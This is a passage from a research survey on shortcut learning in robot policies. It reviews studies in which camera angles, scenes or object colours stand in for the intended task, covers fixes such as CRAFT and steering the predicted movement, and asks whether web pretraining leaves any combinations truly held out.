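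In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) traced part of the problem to how researchers assemble robot data. They examined Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million robot episodes that many laboratories recorded separately. Each laboratory's sub-dataset tends to have few scenes, camera positions and tasks, and the sub-datasets look quite different from one another. Of 182,158 task instructions, only 165 appear in more than one sub-dataset. The background or camera angle can therefore reveal which sub-dataset a picture belongs to and narrow down the task. In one simulated scene, three policies trained on the collection were told to put a spoon on a towel, but all three went to pick up a Coke can, a task from a different sub-dataset.

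Like Higgins and colleagues, whose description of scenes they adopt, Xing, Luo and colleagues treat a picture as the product of separate factors. They call the factors that matter to the task u and the others, such as camera angle, v. Their measure of the link between the two is mutual information scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

Ī(u, v) = 2 × I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v))

For two equally large sub-datasets that share no tasks or camera angles, and where task and angle are independent within each, this becomes

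Ī(u, v) = 4 / (C + 4)

where C adds up the variety of tasks and angles inside the two sub-datasets, in bits. With one task and one angle in each, C is 0 and the link is 1. With four equally common tasks and four angles in each, C is 8 and the link falls to a third.

The unscaled mutual information is 1 bit in both cases, because any camera angle still identifies the sub-dataset. More variety makes the shortcut a smaller part of what there is to learn, but removing it requires the sub-datasets to overlap and their proportions to match. A second formula in the paper puts the link at zero once the sub-datasets share all their values, which isn't true in general. Suppose 90% of the tasks in one sub-dataset involve cups and 90% of its pictures come from the left camera, while both figures are 10% in the other. Every value is shared, but the camera angle still gives about 0.32 bits of information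 about the task.

Controlled experiments mostly supported the theory. In a simulator, the researchers trained policies with one range of camera angles paired with one set of starting positions for a bowl, and a second range paired with a second set. They then tested the policies with the pairings swapped. When the camera ranges were narrow and far apart, the policies failed every time. Widening the ranges or bringing them closer together led to some successes, even for π0, a Physical Intelligence model already trained on a great deal of robot data. But more variety did harm when it created new links between camera angle and task. Giving each of ten tasks its own camera angle, instead of using two angles in all, reduced one policy's success to zero.

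The clearest numbers came from an experiment with a real robot arm. Demonstrations with a tissue bag came only from the left camera and those with a snack bag only from the right, although both bags were always on the table. The researchers then swapped the cameras and ran ten trials for each swap. People watching the videos scored each trial 1 for a clear shortcut, 0.5 for an ambiguous one and 0 for none.

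| Training of π0 | Average shortcut score | Success with cameras swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Two bags, one camera each | 0.6 | 20% |
| With a third object, seen from both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| With each picture redrawn from the other camera's position | 0.15 | 55% |

The third object plays the same role as the cakes and balloons in the 2017 split, which appear in both rooms. Two cameras and three objects make six combinations, and training now covers four, the fewest that can link every camera and object. If half of each camera's demonstrations show the third object, the information that the camera gives about the task falls from 1 bit to 0.5. Of the robot experiments here, this one is the most similar to the pink room setup, and a shortcut that had looked severe disappeared. The extra demonstrations may have helped simply by adding data.

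Redrawing the pictures is a different kind of remedy because it shows the policy an artificial version of the combination that the test is supposed to hold out. Another fix in the paper, pasting objects into each other's scenes, does the same. It lowered the shortcut score on the real robot from 0.8 to 0.25 in a test with a banana and a watermelon. Both are sensible ways to make a robot work better, but success afterwards is weaker evidence of how it handles combinations it has never seen.

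### Same scene, different request

If each training scene is paired with only one task, a policy can succeed without using the instruction. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Encoded but Not in Control* by leaving a scene unchanged and asking for a different object in it. Across ten simulated scenes, four policies went for the object they had been trained to pick up in that scene in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials, depending on the policy, and for the requested object in 0.5% to 13.0%. On a real robot, two of the policies went for the trained object in 80.8% and 94.2% of trials.

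These robots still had their old skills. In simulation they completed the old task in 69.5% to 95.0% of trials, even though the instruction asked for something else. Simple linear classifiers could identify the requested object from the policies' internal codes, so the policies had the right information but didn't act on it. The same could happen in the pink room, even with a disentangled representation.

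*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) found a more mixed pattern in one experiment on the same family of tasks. After the instruction was changed, the policy completed the requested task in 28% of episodes, the scene's usual task in 30% and neither in 42%. Some of the episodes in which it completed neither may well be failures of skill.

A policy that follows the instruction may still be using a shortcut, either to the object's usual place in the scene or to a place it associates with the object's name. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) swapped the requested object with another one in the scene. Five of six policies then closed the gripper almost only where the requested object had been in training. When the researchers instead kept the scene unchanged and asked for a different object, three policies went to the scene's usual spot. The other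 three, all from the π family, had learned to associate an object's name with a location, and mostly went to where the newly requested object had stood in its own training scenes.

One of these policies, π0.5, did seem to locate the moved object, since the parts of the network that process its name drew information from the right area of the picture. Zhang and colleagues then blocked two routes by which the instruction reaches the robot's movements. The policy normally reached the moved object in 29 of 200 episodes. Blocking the route through the picture reduced this to zero, while blocking the direct route raised it to 64. With the direct route blocked, the policy still reached objects in their usual places in 199 of 200 episodes.

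Their fix adjusts the predicted movement v without any retraining:

ṽ = v + a × v_g − b × v_d

Here v_g is the change the picture route makes to the movement, v_d is the change the direct route makes, a sets how strongly to boost v_g, and b sets how strongly to suppress v_d. On a standard set of tasks with moved objects, success rose from 16.6% to 40.8%. A policy can therefore score low on a test and still contain a usable version of the intended rule alongside the shortcut.

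### Cubes and plates of matching colours

Yang, Na and colleagues (2026) built a split in *Same Scene, Different Task* that is easy to compare with rooms and objects. A robot picks up one of four coloured cubes and puts it on one of four coloured plates. The demonstrations cover only the four matching pairs, such as the blue cube on the blue plate, and the other 12 combinations are for testing. The cube's colour therefore predicts the plate perfectly in training. These are the success rates in simulation, including those for CRAFT, the researchers' own training method:

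| Policy | Matching pairs, standard training | New pairs, standard training | New pairs, CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 100.0% | 8.4% | 84.2% |
| π0 | 100.0% | 2.8% | 64.3% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 98.8% | 1.1% | 72.1% |

In a harder version, the robot also had to press a coloured button. Success on new combinations was about 1% or less with standard training and between 31.9% and 62.6% with CRAFT. On a real robot with cubes and plates, CRAFT raised successes on new pairs from 9 to 43 out of 60. On the matching pairs, the robot succeeded 19 out of 20 times with either method.

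CRAFT changes instructions during training. Suppose a demonstration shows the robot carrying the blue cube to the blue plate, and the instruction is changed to name the green plate. No recording shows the right movement from that position, but some show the robot putting the green cube on the green plate, so CRAFT uses those. It gives the policy two internal codes, a skill code for what to do now and a state code for what the camera sees. It takes the skill code from the example with the changed instruction and the state code from the green-plate recording, then trains the policy to reproduce the recorded movement from the two. The skill code therefore has to come to mean "put it on the green plate", whichever cube the robot is holding.

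The two separate codes were not enough alone. With π0.5, they gave 1.9% success on new pairs, and adding an objective that organised the skill code by skill lowered this to 0.3%. Changing the instruction for the current step raised success to 14.7%, and also changing it for later steps produced the full 84.2%. This fits earlier evidence from image models and simulated robots that separating factors doesn't guarantee a policy will combine them properly.

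A policy trained with CRAFT has already seen instructions for the new pairs during training, but not demonstrations of them. Researchers could test whether CRAFT teaches policies to combine skills in general by leaving a few pairs out of the changed instructions as well. Yang and colleagues also used the test results to choose which saved version of each policy to report. That probably raised all the scores a little, though hardly enough to explain a rise from 8.4% to 84.2%.

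They gave publicly released policies five new combinations of familiar objects and destinations, then recorded which task the robot actually completed. The same breakdown would be useful for the pink room.

| Policy | Requested task | A familiar task instead | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 50.9% | 41.2% | 7.9% |
| π0-FAST | 19.5% | 46.8% | 33.7% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 2.0% | 66.7% | 31.3% |
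| π0 | 2.9% | 58.9% | 38.1% |

When told to put the wine bottle on the stove, π0.5 put it on the rack instead, as in one of its training tasks. When robots completed a familiar task instead of the requested one, the two tasks nearly always shared an object or a destination. In some of the episodes in the last column, the robot did not even grasp the object. A success rate alone would not distinguish choosing the wrong target from failing to perform the skill.

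### Which part of an instruction wins?

In *Scale Up Strategically*, Qi, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested which factors policies use as shortcuts. They describe instructions as combinations of a verb, a colour, an object, a size and a position. They trained policies with two of these factors linked, so that, for example, cubes were always red and cups always blue. They then asked the robot for a blue cup when the table held only a blue star and a red cup, so it had to follow either the colour or the object.

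If N₁ trials follow the first factor and N₂ the second, the Factor Dominance Rate is

FDR = (N₁ − N₂) / (N₁ + N₂)

When colour was tested against object type, π0.5 followed colour in about 79% of the trials where it followed either (a rate of 57.3%). The other five policies also followed colour more often than object type, but by smaller margins. Size was usually the weakest factor. An AI model judged the videos and agreed with human judges on 88.7% of a sample of 80.

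An impossible instruction has no right answer, so this test measures a preference, like the choice between a yellow gem and a red line in the maze studies. If seek-avoid agents share the preference for colour, they would readily use wall colour, which would be a problem for a test with coloured rooms. However, these results come from instructions about an object's own colour.

The researchers then used the ranking to decide which demonstrations to collect. On a grid of two factors, their method holds fixed the factor that policies tend to neglect and records every value of the other, then adds the diagonal and the cells next to it. They compared this with random choice and with an L-shaped set, which covers one full row and one full column. On a two-by-two grid, the L-shaped set is the same as the 2017 split.

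They tried the three methods on a real robot in four experiments, each with up to 200 demonstrations and 48 test trials per method. In total, the L succeeded in 64 of 192 trials, random choice in 88 and their own method in 119. The L never shows both factors changing at once, which is the weakness that the survey of zero-shot generalisation predicts for such splits. However, the trials covered all 16 instructions in each grid, including ones the robot had practised, so the totals can't show how much of the difference comes from generalisation. In simulation, their method usually matched or beat the alternatives, but with verbs and sizes it reached 51%, compared with 68% for random choice.

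### How close are these tests to the pink room?

| Test | What plays the room | What it predicts in training | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pink room, 2017 | Wall colour | Slightly, which pair of objects is present | Unclear from the score |
| Hoftijzer and colleagues | Wall colour | Which room holds the target | Searches the wrong room |
| Xing, Luo and colleagues | Camera angle | The requested task | Does the other task |
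| Jiang and colleagues | The whole scene | The requested object | Takes the usual object |
| Zhang and colleagues | The object's name | Where the object is | Reaches for the old place |
| Yang and colleagues | The cube's colour | The correct plate | Uses the familiar pairing, or fails the task |
| Qi and colleagues | One word of the instruction | Another word | Follows one word and ignores the other |

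Except in the pink room, the feature that stands in for the room predicts the right action almost perfectly during training. These tests are therefore closer to the hypothetical case of oranges in blue rooms and apples in red ones, where an agent can succeed in training by using the shortcut alone. They show that policies readily learn such a shortcut, but they are a poor guide to how often an agent would fail when some objects are only more common with certain wall colours.

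The robot policies also receive an instruction at test time that states the intended target, so a robot that puts the bottle on the rack has clearly done the wrong thing. A seek-avoid agent gets no such instruction about cans in the pink room, so its failure there is weaker evidence of a mistake.

### Is anything held out after training on the web?

If a policy is built on a web-trained model, that model may have been trained on pictures or descriptions of the test combination before the policy's first demonstration. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for vision-language models, argues that such training makes it hard to tell familiar data from unfamiliar data, so a list of new categories is no longer enough to define a fair test.

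However, *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports that many plausible pairings of an object and a property are rare or missing even in LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned pictures from the web. A missing pairing may still be easy for a model if its parts are common. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) found that CLIP's success in matching pictures and text for new combinations depended on how often each object had appeared in training. A robot's success with a new combination may therefore reflect how common the objects are online more than how well its policy combines them.

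Developers often call things "unseen" when they are missing only from the robot data. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) describes sunglasses, a plush doll and a toy duck as entirely absent from pretraining, but attributes the robot's success with them partly to the broad coverage of its general training data. *GR-3 Technical Report* (2025) similarly attributes a robot's handling of new objects to training on web pictures and text alongside robot recordings. This ability is useful, but it depends on the objects appearing elsewhere in the training data, much as DARLA's vision network had already been trained on hats and cans against pink walls.

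*From Intention to Execution* (2025) defends the narrower definition. The paper counts as new any object that never appears in the robot data used for the final training, because users mainly want to know whether a robot can go beyond the demonstrations they have paid for. This definition has the advantage of being checkable. The researchers listed every object in their robot dataset before choosing new ones. They also tested new relations between familiar objects, such as putting a carrot on a sponge.

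When the earlier training data is too large to search, comparing results on two test splits can help. *Sequential Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2024) acknowledges that nobody can be sure which combinations appeared in a language model's pretraining data, so it also tests models on a random split, where training and test combinations are alike. The models did much better on the random split than on the held-out combinations, so any earlier exposure had not made the new combinations easy.

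The robot results support the same conclusion. CLIP's training data very likely included green kitchens, yet a robot using CLIP's vision failed to find the fridge in one. Web training may have taught these policies to recognise the objects and rooms, but later training still made the robot rely on a shortcut. A failure on a held-out combination is therefore informative whatever the earlier training data included.

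Success is harder to interpret because it can also reflect what a model learned before it saw the demonstrations. In the study of cubes and plates, π0.5 and π0 received the same demonstrations. When the researchers adjusted only a small set of added weights in the vision-language part of each model, π0.5 succeeded with 46.3% of new pairs and π0 with 1.0%. Their different earlier training probably accounts for much of this gap.

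A robot model's training data can include episodes related to a task that seems new. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports first signs that the company's new model can recombine skills to solve new problems, such as using kitchen appliances it had not been trained on. In one example, the model loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer, but only with step-by-step coaching. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM like generalization flaws included* reports that the team searched the training data and found two related episodes. Even so few episodes could matter, since in CoinRun a small share of unusual training levels was enough to change what the agents pursued.
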